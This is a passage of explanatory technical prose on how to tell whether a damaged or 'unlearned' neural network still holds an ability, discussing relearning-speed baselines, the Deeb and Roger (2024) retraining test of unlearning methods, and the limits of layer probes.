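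The speed of relearning is harder to interpret. A damaged network can relearn an ability faster than a network with random weights learns it, simply because it still has useful general features and well-scaled weights. A fairer comparison is a network with similar training that never had the ability. If the damaged network relearns faster than this one, some trace of the ability probably survived. Slow relearning doesn't show that every trace was lost, since a network that has lost plasticity may learn slowly even if a trace remains.

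Another approach is to retrain a model on some facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024) did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to evaluate methods meant to make language models forget. They retrained the models on part of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on separate facts that one couldn't guess from the retraining examples. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

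The retraining could not have taught the models those answers, so the weights must still have held them. But the weights can hold a fact that is absent from a particular layer's activations on a particular prompt, and a probe of that layer would then correctly find nothing.
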